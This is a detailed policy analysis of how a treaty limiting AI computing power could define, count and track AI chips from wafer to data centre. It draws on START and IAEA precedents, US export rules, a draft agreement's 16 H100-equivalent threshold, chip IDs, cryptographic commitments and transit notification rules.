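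In January 2026, NVIDIA went back to counting each module as one GPU and called the same rack Vera Rubin NVL72, according to Lockwood's public notes on computing hardware from that time. NVIDIA's own figures now fit that way of counting. It lists 12 petabytes of HBM for its installation of 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 300 gigabytes each, which is close to the 288 gigabytes of a whole module and about twice the share of one die.

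The rack's hardware stayed the same when its name changed. But if a treaty capped "GPUs" without defining them, a state with 10,000 of these racks could have declared 1,440,000 GPUs in 2025 and 720,000 in 2026, citing the manufacturer's own usage both times.

### Why the first-stage rule does not carry over

START treated a missile's first stage as the whole missile, which worked because each missile had exactly one. The number of processor dies in a module varies by product, so the die is a poor equivalent, even though it does the computing and seems the natural choice. An H100 has one, a Blackwell or Rubin module has two, and NVIDIA has planned a larger Rubin module with four. AMD's MI300X has eight small dies that calculate, on top of four others that handle memory and connections.

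The table shows what a cap of 10,000 calculating dies would allow. The last column uses the makers' published speeds for 16-bit numbers.

| Module | Calculating dies per module | Modules under the cap | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell) | 2 | 5,000 | about 11,400 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2 | 5,000 | about 20,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 8 | 1,250 | about 1,650 |

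A state that bought Rubin modules could have about 12 times as much computing power as one that bought MI300Xs. If the treaty counted every processor die, including the four in each MI300X that do not calculate, the state that bought MI300Xs could have only 833 of them.

Each module has exactly one substrate, so counting substrates would give the right number of modules. But a substrate is a passive base with no computing power, and many suppliers can make it. A missile's first stage was both unique to the missile and difficult to build. In a module, the parts that are difficult to build are the dies and the HBM, and their numbers vary. A module is more like the Soviet missiles that moved fully assembled, for which the whole missile was the accountable item.

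Counting whole modules has its own weakness, because designers can fit more computing power into each one. Under a cap of 10,000 modules, a state that replaced H100s with Rubins would have four times as much computing power at 16-bit precision and nearly nine times as much at 8-bit. Stating the cap in H100-equivalents would solve this.

The parties would then have to prevent a state from declaring a low number for a new type. START dealt with this problem for warheads by generally counting a new type of missile as carrying the largest number of warheads the owner had released, or practised releasing, in any flight test of that type. Since an owner could have tested a large missile with very few warheads, the treaty also set a minimum for some new types. This was 40% of the weight the missile could throw, divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type and rounded down. A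 missile that could throw 1,100 kilograms, tested with a single warhead of 100 kilograms, would have counted as carrying at least four.

A chip treaty could use both parts of this rule. Each module would count at the highest speed that any module of its type had reached in a test. A minimum based on the total area of the module's processor dies would stop a maker from getting a low count by testing a large module with half its circuits switched off, then switching them on later. The minimum would overstate the speed of chips whose makers had permanently disabled part of the die, as NVIDIA did with the H20 for China. It would also have to be revised regularly, because newer manufacturing processes get more speed from the same area.

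### When memory stops being counted as memory

If a treaty counts modules and limits loose HBM separately, a stack of memory has to leave the HBM count when it becomes part of a module. American export rules already make a similar switch. Since December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence to export HBM by itself to China, Macau and other places under an American arms embargo. The rule applies to memory whose speed divided by its area exceeds two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that covers 110 square millimetres and moves 819 gigabytes a second has a ratio of 7.4. According to the bureau, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold.

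Once a plant has packaged the stack with a processor, the HBM category no longer applies. The bureau classifies the whole module by its processing performance, provided that processing is its main function. A stack attached only to a small chip that manages its connections is still legally HBM. The bureau is concerned with memory that a buyer could build into a new AI chip, and it considers the rules on finished chips sufficient for memory already inside one.

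Those rules depend on the processor's performance, so a weak processor with a lot of HBM may need no licence. A buyer who wanted the memory could order such modules and take them apart. Notebookcheck has described HBM attached loosely enough for Chinese buyers to remove, so the risk may be more than theoretical. A treaty could require a stack to be permanently bonded before it leaves the memory count, and return it to that count if anyone removes it.

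The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* shows how the two counts could be reconciled. The exception lets companies from the United States and certain friendly countries send slower types of HBM to packaging plants in the restricted places without a licence. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the memory must go to the plant without passing through a distributor. The finished chips must generally stay below the performance thresholds. If the plant does not belong to a company from the United States or a friendly country, it must send the finished chips back to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many HBM stacks as it sent. A difference of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before any more goods move. If the exporter cannot explain the difference, it must report to the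 bureau within 60 days.

Suppose an exporter sends 80,000 stacks for 10,000 modules with eight stacks each. The 1% tolerance is 800 stacks, enough for 100 modules. If 3% of the modules fail in packaging, the finished modules contain 2,400 fewer stacks than the exporter sent, and the warning applies even though nobody has stolen anything. At the scale of a treaty, a 1% tolerance would also be too large. For 10 million stacks a year, it would be 100,000 stacks, enough for 12,500 modules, which is more than Baker's lower figure for a serious violation. Inspectors would have to account for the stacks in failed modules separately and allow a much smaller difference for the rest.

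## Counting from the board, the server or the installation

A packaged module cannot run until it has power, cooling and a connection to other computers. A treaty could therefore start counting later: when a module goes onto a board, when a server passes its factory test, or when an operator switches the server on in a declared data centre. The count would then be closer to the computing power in use, but finished chips could accumulate without being counted.

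### When a module goes onto a board

The word "board" can mean two objects. For NVIDIA's large H100 servers, a factory solders each module to a small card, and workers then plug eight of these cards into a larger board. A drafter who wrote "mounted on a board" would have to say which step counts.

An inspector at the assembly line could watch modules arrive in trays and count them on each board before workers cover them with cooling plates. The company that runs the line would report the number. It usually works under contract for a chip designer or server maker, so inspectors could check the number against that customer's orders and invoices.

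The owner could delay the count by leaving modules in their trays. A deadline like the one for silos would limit the delay, because a module would count 60 days after it left the packaging plant, even if it was still in its tray. Satellites could detect the digging that started the 60 days for a silo, but nobody outside a packaging plant can see a module leave, so inspectors would need a record from the plant. Parties that had such a record could start counting there instead. A deadline for servers or installations has the same drawback.

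Modules can also be taken off their boards. A technician can unplug an H100's card from one large board and fit it to another, and a repair shop with the right equipment can unsolder the module itself. If boards were the accountable item, a state could take 8,000 modules off 1,000 boards, have the empty boards destroyed in front of inspectors and keep the modules. The treaty could prevent this by starting the count when a module is mounted on a board, but making the module, with its own identifier, the accountable item.

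### When a server passes its factory test

An inspector can learn more from a finished server than from a loose module. Software on the server can list the modules inside, with their serial numbers and memory. An agreed test program could also measure how fast the modules exchange data, which nobody can measure by testing them separately. Servers already go through burn-in, so this test would add little work. The server maker would report the result.

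However, the server maker also decides when to run the test and what counts as a pass. It could ship servers untested, or leave a minor fault in place so that they fail the test. A buyer could also avoid the server factory, since NVIDIA sells single modules and subsystems that the buyer can fit into servers itself.

Two ideas from START would help. The count could start when a server leaves the factory instead of when it is tested, and the parties could define a server factory by the work done there. A server would then count when it first left any building where workers had fitted AI modules into it. This would still miss servers whose operator fits the modules inside the data centre, because those servers never leave the building. To cover them, the rule would need a second event, such as the first connection to power.

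### When an operator switches the server on

An inspector in a working data centre can check nearly everything that matters about a server. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On* reports that NVIDIA's GB300 rack, a later version of the Blackwell rack, is liquid-cooled, has 72 modules and can require up to 142 kilowatts. The inspector could read the rack's labels, compare its list of modules with the declaration, and follow its pipes and cables.

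Power meters offer a rough check on the number of chips. A hall with 10 megawatts for its racks can run about 70 GB300 racks at full load, or about 5,000 modules. If the operator declared only 2,000 modules while the racks drew 10 megawatts, inspectors would want to know what was using the rest of the power. They would need to measure the racks and not just the whole site, because GPUs use only about 40% of the electricity in the most advanced AI data centres at peak operation, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Singh (2026) in *Explained*. Meters also cannot detect servers that are switched off.

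The data-centre operator would report the installation. It could delay the count by leaving racks in their crates, or by running them while claiming they were still being tested. To prevent the second kind of delay, the parties could start the count when a server is first connected to the site's power supply for any purpose. That connection is easier to date than "first use".

The words "in a declared data centre" create a larger problem. Read literally, they mean that a server switched on at a secret site never starts to count, even though this is the case the parties fear most. A safer rule would be to count a server wherever it is first switched on and to treat switching one on at an undeclared site as a separate violation, though inspectors would still have to find the site.

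### Reasons to start late

Racks are much harder to hide than dies. A worker could carry 1,500 dies in a backpack, but a rack of 72 modules weighs more than a tonne. A state would need to transport about 140 racks to move 10,000 modules in this form.

Inspectors would have to visit data centres anyway, to check that declared chips are not doing prohibited work. Some of the methods Baker and colleagues propose for this need equipment on site, such as sensors that record power use and taps that intercept data passing between chips. Inspectors could install this equipment and add the chips to the count during the same visit.

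Of these quantities, installed capacity also comes closest to what a limit on computing power is meant to control. A chip in a crate cannot train an AI system, and a state would not use up its limit on chips it had no electricity to run.

Chip makers would keep more of their secrets, because inspectors would not need to see lot records, yields or images of dies. Data-centre operators also have secrets, including their customers' data and the AI systems they run, but inspectors who check how chips are used have to protect those secrets anyway.

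Late entry would also avoid the problem of putting American or Chinese inspectors in Taiwan, since each party could admit inspectors to data centres on its own soil. It would not deal with chips that a party's companies run in other countries. The United States has begun to regulate some uses of chips abroad. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a Commerce Department rule took effect on 19 November 2026 that can require an overseas data centre to have a licence for chips it already has if it starts using them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule doesn't cap or count chips, but it is a precedent for a legal duty that begins when the use of chips changes, even though the chips have not moved.

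### Finished chips that wait for power

The main objection to starting the count late is that finished chips can sit unused for months. Export rules left NVIDIA with unsold H20s and H200s. Other chips sit unused because their buyers lack electricity or buildings for them.

TechRadar reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says that a company that cannot build fast enough close to power "may actually have" such a stock. But he added that this was his problem at the time, and that he was short of "warm shells", meaning data-centre buildings with power and other infrastructure in place. His remark is good evidence that chips were waiting, but it does not show how many.

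In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon emails about a process called Early Rack Receipt. Through this process, Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion more each month after that. Some American sites did not have enough power for them, so Amazon was storing racks in intermediary warehouses, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast of when all the GPUs would be installed.

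Amazon defended storing finished racks as "best business practice" and said it had systems to track them. IBTimes UK points out that the emails do not show all the incoming racks were idle, or that Amazon had no plan for them. The tracking systems would make the stored racks fairly easy to declare if a treaty required it.

The Amazon case also shows the risk of tying the count to a commercial step. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only once they were finished and delivered to a data centre, but it now takes ownership earlier. If a treaty had started the count when the operator took ownership, this change in purchasing policy would have moved the starting point without any change in the hardware.

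The number of finished modules waiting to be powered up could be large. In August 2026, Amazon and NVIDIA said they planned to install two million more GPUs in Amazon's data centres during 2027 and 2028, an average of about 83,000 a month. If "GPU" here means a module and each one waits three months between leaving the server factory and being powered up, about 250,000 will be waiting at any time. The three-month wait is an assumption, but the shortage of power may last for years. Singh reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data-centre developers face a net power shortfall of 32 gigawatts, or 34%, through 2028.

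A power shortage that keeps chips in warehouses also keeps them out of use, so a defender of late entry could fairly argue that an accidental surplus is harmless. The argument is weaker for a state preparing to break out of the treaty. That state could build the power supply and cooling first and store the racks until everything was ready, or it could replace old racks in a declared data centre with newer ones that do more calculations per kilowatt. In either case, the remaining work would be delivery, connection and testing, and other states might have only weeks to respond.

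Operators could also upgrade servers after they have been counted. If inspectors rate a server when it is first switched on, and the operator later swaps its modules for stronger ones that fit the same boards, the declared figure will be too low. The treaty would have to treat each newly installed module as a new entry, which again requires inspectors to identify modules as well as servers.

### A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents

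The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, applies its main duties to groups of chips. Its central term, "covered chip cluster", means a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,280 gigabytes). Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same task.

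Two servers with eight H100s each hold exactly 16 chips and stay outside the definition, but a third server in the same building brings all 24 chips under it. One Blackwell rack has about ten times the limit on computing capacity. Chips can also exceed the memory limit before they reach the computing limit. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, do so because they have more memory than ten H100s but are only as fast.

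Under Article V, each party would have to keep its covered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The draft suggests that a verification team should be able to reach any such facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Private owners could retain ownership of their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

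Each party would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its clusters, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their connections to each other, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. The party would have to update it at least every 90 days.

The register is updated every 90 days, so a secret cluster of 1,000 H100s assembled just after one update could pass the draft's training limit well before the next. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at a realistic but optimistic efficiency, would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the draft bans training. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days. The register therefore gives inspectors a record to check, while the draft relies on other measures for early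 warning, including notice of transfers and monitoring of new chips from production to installation.

Under this threshold, whether a chip counts depends on which other chips are near it or connected to it. Under START, a missile counted whether it was alone or in a group. Under the draft, an H100 in a group of 24 belongs on the register, but the same H100 in a server of eight at a separate site does not. Scher and colleagues accept this partly to avoid burdening hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. The 16 chips would also need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level at which the draft starts to require approval for training.

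The other reason for not choosing a lower number is that smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They say that even 16 is likely to be challenging to enforce, but that the number might have to fall to eight.

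Small holdings can still add up to a serious violation. Baker's lower figure for one is 10,000 chips, which is 625 groups of 16. The draft bars parties from splitting up a cluster to escape the rules, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or connecting small groups into a larger one. But a company may have ordinary reasons for owning many small servers, so inspectors who found 625 of them would have to find out why they were separate and whether they had ever worked together. Parties would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips and notice new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip, but expected few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once all clusters were registered.

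The threshold may also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given AI system by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about five H100s could do a year from now what 16 can do today, and fewer than two could do it a year later. This is one of their reasons for restricting algorithm research as well as chips.

The draft is less clear about chips in storage. Its definition refers to "any set of AI chips", and chips in the same place qualify even if nobody has connected them, so a warehouse of unopened racks would seem to need declaring. But the notes to Article V describe clusters as sets of interconnected chips, and a state could cite them to argue that crated chips are exempt. If the definition prevails, finished stock counts before anyone switches it on, which avoids the worst weakness of an installation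 rule.

### What a location check can establish

Once a chip is running, its owner could be required to let it report where it is. In one method, a computer at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time *t* between sending and reply sets a maximum distance:

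distance ≤ *c* × *t* ÷ 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose that the computer is in Singapore and that the chip is supposed to be there too. If the reply takes two milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. If smugglers had taken it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, no reply could arrive in less than about 17 milliseconds.

In this check, a fast reply shows that the chip is near, provided that nobody has extracted its key. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because a congested network may have caused the delay. A missing reply is even harder to interpret, since the chip may be broken, disconnected, in a warehouse or in another country.

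A chip that no owner has ever switched on sends no replies, so it has no last known location. If inspectors have a list of identifiers from the packaging plant, they can see which chips have never replied and ask their owners to produce them. Without the list, they cannot know that the chips exist. Location checks can therefore help inspectors follow chips already in service, but they cannot replace an earlier count.

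In late 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. The requirement covers "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for the last half century.

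The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

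The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser than the location verification requirement that supporters describe, as in the summary relayed by Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require such a mechanism for exported chips. Eastland also describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring, and says that negotiators made few changes to the bill.

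The inventory option is the more useful precedent for a treaty because an auditor can count chips that have never been switched on. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move chips before the auditors arrived. The bill also covers only the chips that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. A treaty between equals would need the same checks on chips that stay in the United States.

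## Chips between stages: identity, transit, storage and scrap

No matter when a chip starts to count under a treaty, it keeps changing form, location and often owner afterward. To maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where each item has been since they last verified it, inspectors must be able to match what arrives at each stage with what left the previous one. For example, counting 500 chips in a buyer's warehouse proves little unless the auditor can tell whether they are the same 500 that left the plant.

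### One die from wafer to rack

A finished wafer usually has a number laser-cut near its edge. Its dies have no marks of their own at first, but the wafer's number and a die's position in the grid identify the die until it is sawn from the wafer.

The die can get its own number when the plant tests the wafer. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, describes an electronic chip ID that the plant burns into fuses on the die. It typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's coordinates. Nobody can restore a blown fuse. According to Cankaya, a forger with electrical access could spoil an ID by blowing more fuses, but to write a chosen number he would have to strip off the package and rebuild part of the circuit with an ion beam. The parties could make a spoiled ID easy to spot, for example by requiring every valid ID to have exactly 64 of its 128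 fuses blown, so that blowing another would make it invalid.

Cankaya calls the ID an industry standard and cites IEEE 1149.1-2013, a standard for testing chips on circuit boards. This is only partly right, because the standard's instruction for reading a chip's ID is optional. A company can comply without giving its chips IDs, and the maker decides what an ID contains. Cankaya infers that TSMC uses such IDs and records them. He is probably correct, because a chip maker needs to trace faults back to a particular wafer, but he cites no statement from TSMC.

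At the packaging plant, a machine picks the die from the cut wafer. The plant's records can then link the die's ID to those of the other processor die and the eight memory stacks in the same module. The plant also marks a serial number on the module's lid. This number is the easiest to read, but also the easiest to fake, because someone can swap the lid or re-mark it.

NVIDIA's H100 and its successors also have a secret key in their hardware. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key so customers can check that a chip is genuine. A counterfeit could report a copied ID, since IDs are not secret, but without the key it could not sign a random message, as a location check requires. The weak point is NVIDIA itself, which could also sign certificates for chips it never declared.

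The board maker and the server maker add their own serial numbers. If each company records which parts went into which product, an inspector in a data centre can trace every die in a rack back to its wafer.

| Stage | Identifier | What the record links it to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | Number near the edge, plus a grid position for each die | The plant's lot records | A die loses this identity when it leaves the wafer |
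| Wafer test | Electronic chip ID | Wafer number and position | Reading it requires electrical contact |
| Packaging | Serial number on the lid | IDs of the dies and memory stacks inside | Someone can swap or re-mark the lid |
| Final test | Secret key and certificate | Module serial number and die IDs | It depends on the company that signs |
| Board and server | Serial numbers on labels | The modules inside | Technicians exchange modules |

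The chip ID lasts longest of these identifiers because it is part of the die. A treaty could make it the permanent identity and treat the other numbers as a changing record of where the die is. A module with two dies would have two IDs, so the parties would need a simple rule for identifying the module, such as using the lower ID.

Cankaya says an inspector can read the ID without opening the package, by connecting a standard adapter to four or five test pins on the board. But makers often lock the test port on finished products to protect their secrets, so the treaty would have to require that the ID stay readable.

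### Publishing a fingerprint of the production record

A record of IDs is useful only if nobody has tampered with it. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing manufacturing secrets. Cankaya argues that insiders who can photograph secrets might also be able to alter production records, perhaps to help smugglers. He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its chip records, which would make later changes detectable without revealing the records' contents.

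The method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint. TSMC would hash the entry for each chip, join the results in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one fingerprint remained, called the root. For four chips with fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄,

root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄)).

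This structure is called a Merkle tree. TSMC would publish a new root each time it added a batch of chips, and keep everything else private. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the records would no longer produce the published root.

To prove that the third chip was in the record, TSMC would give an inspector that chip's entry along with *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The inspector would recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. The proof stays short as the record grows, because doubling the number of chips adds only one fingerprint to it. For about a million chips, the inspector needs 20 fingerprints.

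Cankaya says the commitment would cost practically nothing and reveal nothing sensitive. This seems right for the root alone. A proof for one chip could reveal a little more, because IDs built from lot numbers and coordinates are easy to guess. A rival who saw *h*₄ could hash likely IDs until one matched. TSMC could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

With the commitment in place, TSMC could prove that it had a given entry when it published the root and had not changed it since. If police seized a smuggled chip, its ID would lead to an entry that no insider could have quietly removed. Cankaya stresses the date because a root that TSMC publishes now is more credible than one it publishes during a dispute, when either side might suspect the other of pressuring the company.

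The root does not show how many chips TSMC has made. To check a total, inspectors would have to see all the entries, count them and recalculate the root themselves. Cankaya suggests TSMC could give this access to inspectors with security clearance if they needed it.

The commitment also doesn't show where a chip went, which Cankaya calls the harder question. TSMC's records would have traced the dies that reached Huawei only as far as Sophgo. Cankaya cites a 2019 paper by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs the chip's ID when it hands the chip over. The signatures would show the chip's declared path, though two companies could still sign for a delivery that never took place.

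The commitment also can't show that the original record was complete. A plant could leave out a batch from the start and still publish a valid root for the rest. Cankaya considers this threat somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments wanted them and then keep potential whistleblowers quiet. His argument is persuasive for chips TSMC has already made. It is much weaker for chips made after negotiations begin, when a state would know what to hide, and weaker still for plants on that state's own soil. To detect a missing batch there, inspectors would need physical checks such as a balance of wafers at the plant. They might also find a genuine chip whose ID matched no entry, which would prove that the record was incomplete but not show how much was missing.

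### Who is responsible for a chip on the move

Smugglers often exploit gaps between companies' records. Cankaya mentions a network that American authorities shut down in December 2025. It had used false shipping documents and shell companies to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China. A treaty therefore needs to settle which state is responsible for a shipment, when that responsibility passes to another state, how much notice the sender must give and how long the journey may take.

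The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement has the clearest rules on responsibility. When a state exports nuclear material, it remains responsible until the importing state takes over. The two states agree on when that happens, but it can be no later than when the material reaches its destination. A country does not become responsible just because the material crosses its territory or travels on its ships or aircraft. Exactly one of the two states therefore has to account for the material at any time. For shipments above a set amount, the exporter normally has to notify the agency at least two weeks before preparing the material for shipping. Smaller shipments to the same state within three months count together, so the exporter cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a large one.

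START's negotiators mostly settled for notice after a missile had been moved. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the owner of a non-deployed missile had to report a journey no later than 48 hours after it ended. The report gave the type of missile, the places and dates of departure and arrival, the means of transport and, for mobile missiles, the unique identifier. Since a journey could take up to 30 days, the other side might not receive a report until 32 days after the missile set off.

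The rules were stricter when a mobile launcher moved to another base with its missile on board. The owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice before departure and report the arrival within 48 hours. For a road-mobile launcher, the arrival report also had to list where it had been, with at least one location for every four days outside its deployment area. Article VI of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991) limited the move to 25 days. Only 15% of a state's deployed road-mobile launchers, or five if that was more, could be away from their bases' restricted areas for such moves at one time. These rules were probably stricter because a loaded launcher on the road was ready for use, unlike a spare missile in a railcar.

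The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further than either precedent. Under Article V, paragraph 6, a party must give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips at home or abroad, and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve the move. Inspectors may observe it. For an international transfer, both states must coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a party may move chips first and report as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks the report.

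| | Spare missiles under START | Exported nuclear material | AI chips under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Within 48 hours after arrival | Normally two weeks before preparation for shipping | At least 14 days before the move |
| Approval by others | Not required | Not required from the agency | Required |
| Time limit for the journey | 30 days | No general limit | None in Article V |
| Responsibility | The owner | The exporter until an agreed handover, at the latest on arrival | Both states coordinate custody and receipt |

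Approval would usually be a formality, since another article of the draft presumes it for transfers within and between parties. The 14 days would not slow production much if companies announced their shipments in advance. If a company gave notice only when a batch was ready, each leg would take two weeks longer. At 30,000 modules a week, that would leave 60,000 more modules waiting at each stop.

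Paragraph 6 also has no minimum quantity. Read literally, it would require a laboratory to give two weeks' notice and get international approval before moving a single H100 across town. The nuclear rule, which combines a minimum amount with a three-month total, would be a better model.

A workable rule for chips could combine the three. The sender would announce a schedule 14 days ahead and supply the list of chip IDs on the day of dispatch. The sending state would remain responsible for the chips until the receiver had checked the IDs and signed for the shipment, which it would have to do within 48 hours of arrival. If no receipt came by an agreed deadline, the chips would stay in the sending state's count and inspectors would start looking for them. A cap on the share of a state's chips in transit, like START's 15%, would stop the state from keeping chips away from inspectors by moving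 them constantly. This combination is an inference from the precedents and does not appear in any of them.

### From Arizona to Taiwan to a third country

NVIDIA's newest supply routes would test such a rule. In July 2026, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026) reported that TSMC had made some of the first GB300 chips in Arizona, but that they still had to fly to Taiwan for packaging. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) also found that Blackwell chips made in Arizona were packaged offshore. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, TSMC still did all its advanced packaging in Asia when it broke ground on its fifth fab in Arizona.

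The route may become shorter because TSMC plans at least two packaging plants at its Arizona site. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand capacity in the state (Chen 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*).

After packaging, modules can go to several countries. Some may return to the United States, since NVIDIA says Wistron's plant in Fort Worth, Texas, is already producing GB300 "superchips", boards that join GPUs to a general-purpose processor. Foxconn announced in 2024 that it was building a plant in Mexico for the earlier GB200 version. The example below assumes the modules go to Mexico, though it is not clear that any Arizona-made dies take this route.

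A carrier of 25 wafers holds 1,575 dies, of which 1,125 are usable, if each wafer matches the illustrative H100 figures of 63 candidate dies and 45 usable ones. The plant in Taiwan builds 562 modules with two dies each and has one die left over. If 2% of the modules fail, 11 drop out and 551 go on to Mexico. The factory there needs 504 for seven racks, so 47 remain loose.

| Place | Main product | Other items that need a record | State responsible |
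|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 1,125 usable dies | 450 rejected dies | United States, until receipt in Taiwan |
| Taiwan | 551 working modules | 450 rejected dies, 11 failed modules, one spare die | Depends on Taiwan's status under the treaty |
| Mexico | 504 modules in seven racks | 47 loose modules | Mexico, from receipt |

Inspectors who compared only the main products would see 1,125 dies go in and 551 working modules come out. The linked records show that the working modules contain 1,102 dies, the failed modules contain 22, and one die is unused. The 562 modules, working and failed, also require 4,496 stacks of memory, which would probably come from South Korea or another country with its own export records.

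If the wafers travel whole, the 450 rejects cross the Pacific with the good dies, so the United States cannot watch the rejects being destroyed on its own soil. If the plant tests the wafers only after they reach Taiwan, the dies also leave Arizona without IDs, and nobody knows how many work. A treaty could require the test before export, or rely on the wafer numbers and count all 1,575 dies until the test results arrive.

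Taiwan's status could be the biggest obstacle. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as integrated circuits designed mainly for AI, which could include unpackaged dies. Their draft sets a presumption of denial for any transfer to a state or entity outside the agreement. If Taiwan were outside it, sending dies there for packaging, a routine step in NVIDIA's production, would need a special exception. To avoid this, they suggest a three-way arrangement with the United States, like the one under which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Without such an arrangement, the United States could accept responsibility for the dies during packaging, but it would have no right to inspect the plant.

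The chips travel by air, so the journey should be short. A ten-day limit would leave time for customs and delays. START's 30-day limit would give a smuggler 20 more days.

### Stored chips, spares and returns

Chips in storage do not change form, so seals and cameras can keep a count valid for a long time. Scher and colleagues quote agency figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. A bank of 2 million usable dies, at 45 per wafer, would take up about 44,400 wafers, stored in about 1,780 carriers. Inspectors could seal the carriers and check 1,780 seals instead of 2 million dies. Before sealing, they would test dies from a random sample of wafers to confirm that the contents matched the declaration. Dies already cut and packed in trays would be harder to check, so the parties might require owners to keep stored wafers whole until they were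 ready to package the dies.

Data-centre operators also need spare modules. If 5% of a million modules fail each year, they need 50,000 replacements a year, five times Baker's lower figure for a serious violation. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with six world powers, Iran stored its excess first-generation centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, under the agency's monitoring and could take them out only to replace failed or damaged ones. If the stock fell to 500 or fewer, Iran could build more, but no faster than machines were failing, and it could not let the stock rise above 500. A chip treaty could likewise let an operator take out a spare only after putting the failed module into a monitored store, so that the number of modules in service stayed the same.

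START also covered missiles that left their launchers for maintenance. In the treaty text that FAS reproduces, a missile removed from a submarine still counted as being in its launcher until another missile replaced it. In the meantime, the owner could keep it only at a facility approved for spare missiles or in transit to one. A module sent for repair could similarly count at its old data centre until the operator installed a replacement. The repairer might return the module on a new board with a new serial number, so the record would have to follow the chip ID.

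Some chips will go missing. Under START's notification protocol, the owner had five days after an accidental loss to report where and when it was thought to have happened, and the circumstances if it knew them. Such a report would be a rare and serious event for a missile, but a loss rate of only 0.1% among 10 million chip modules would mean 10,000 missing modules. If a state could deduct lost chips from its total, it would have an incentive to lose them. A safer rule would keep missing chips in the count until someone found them or proved they had been destroyed.

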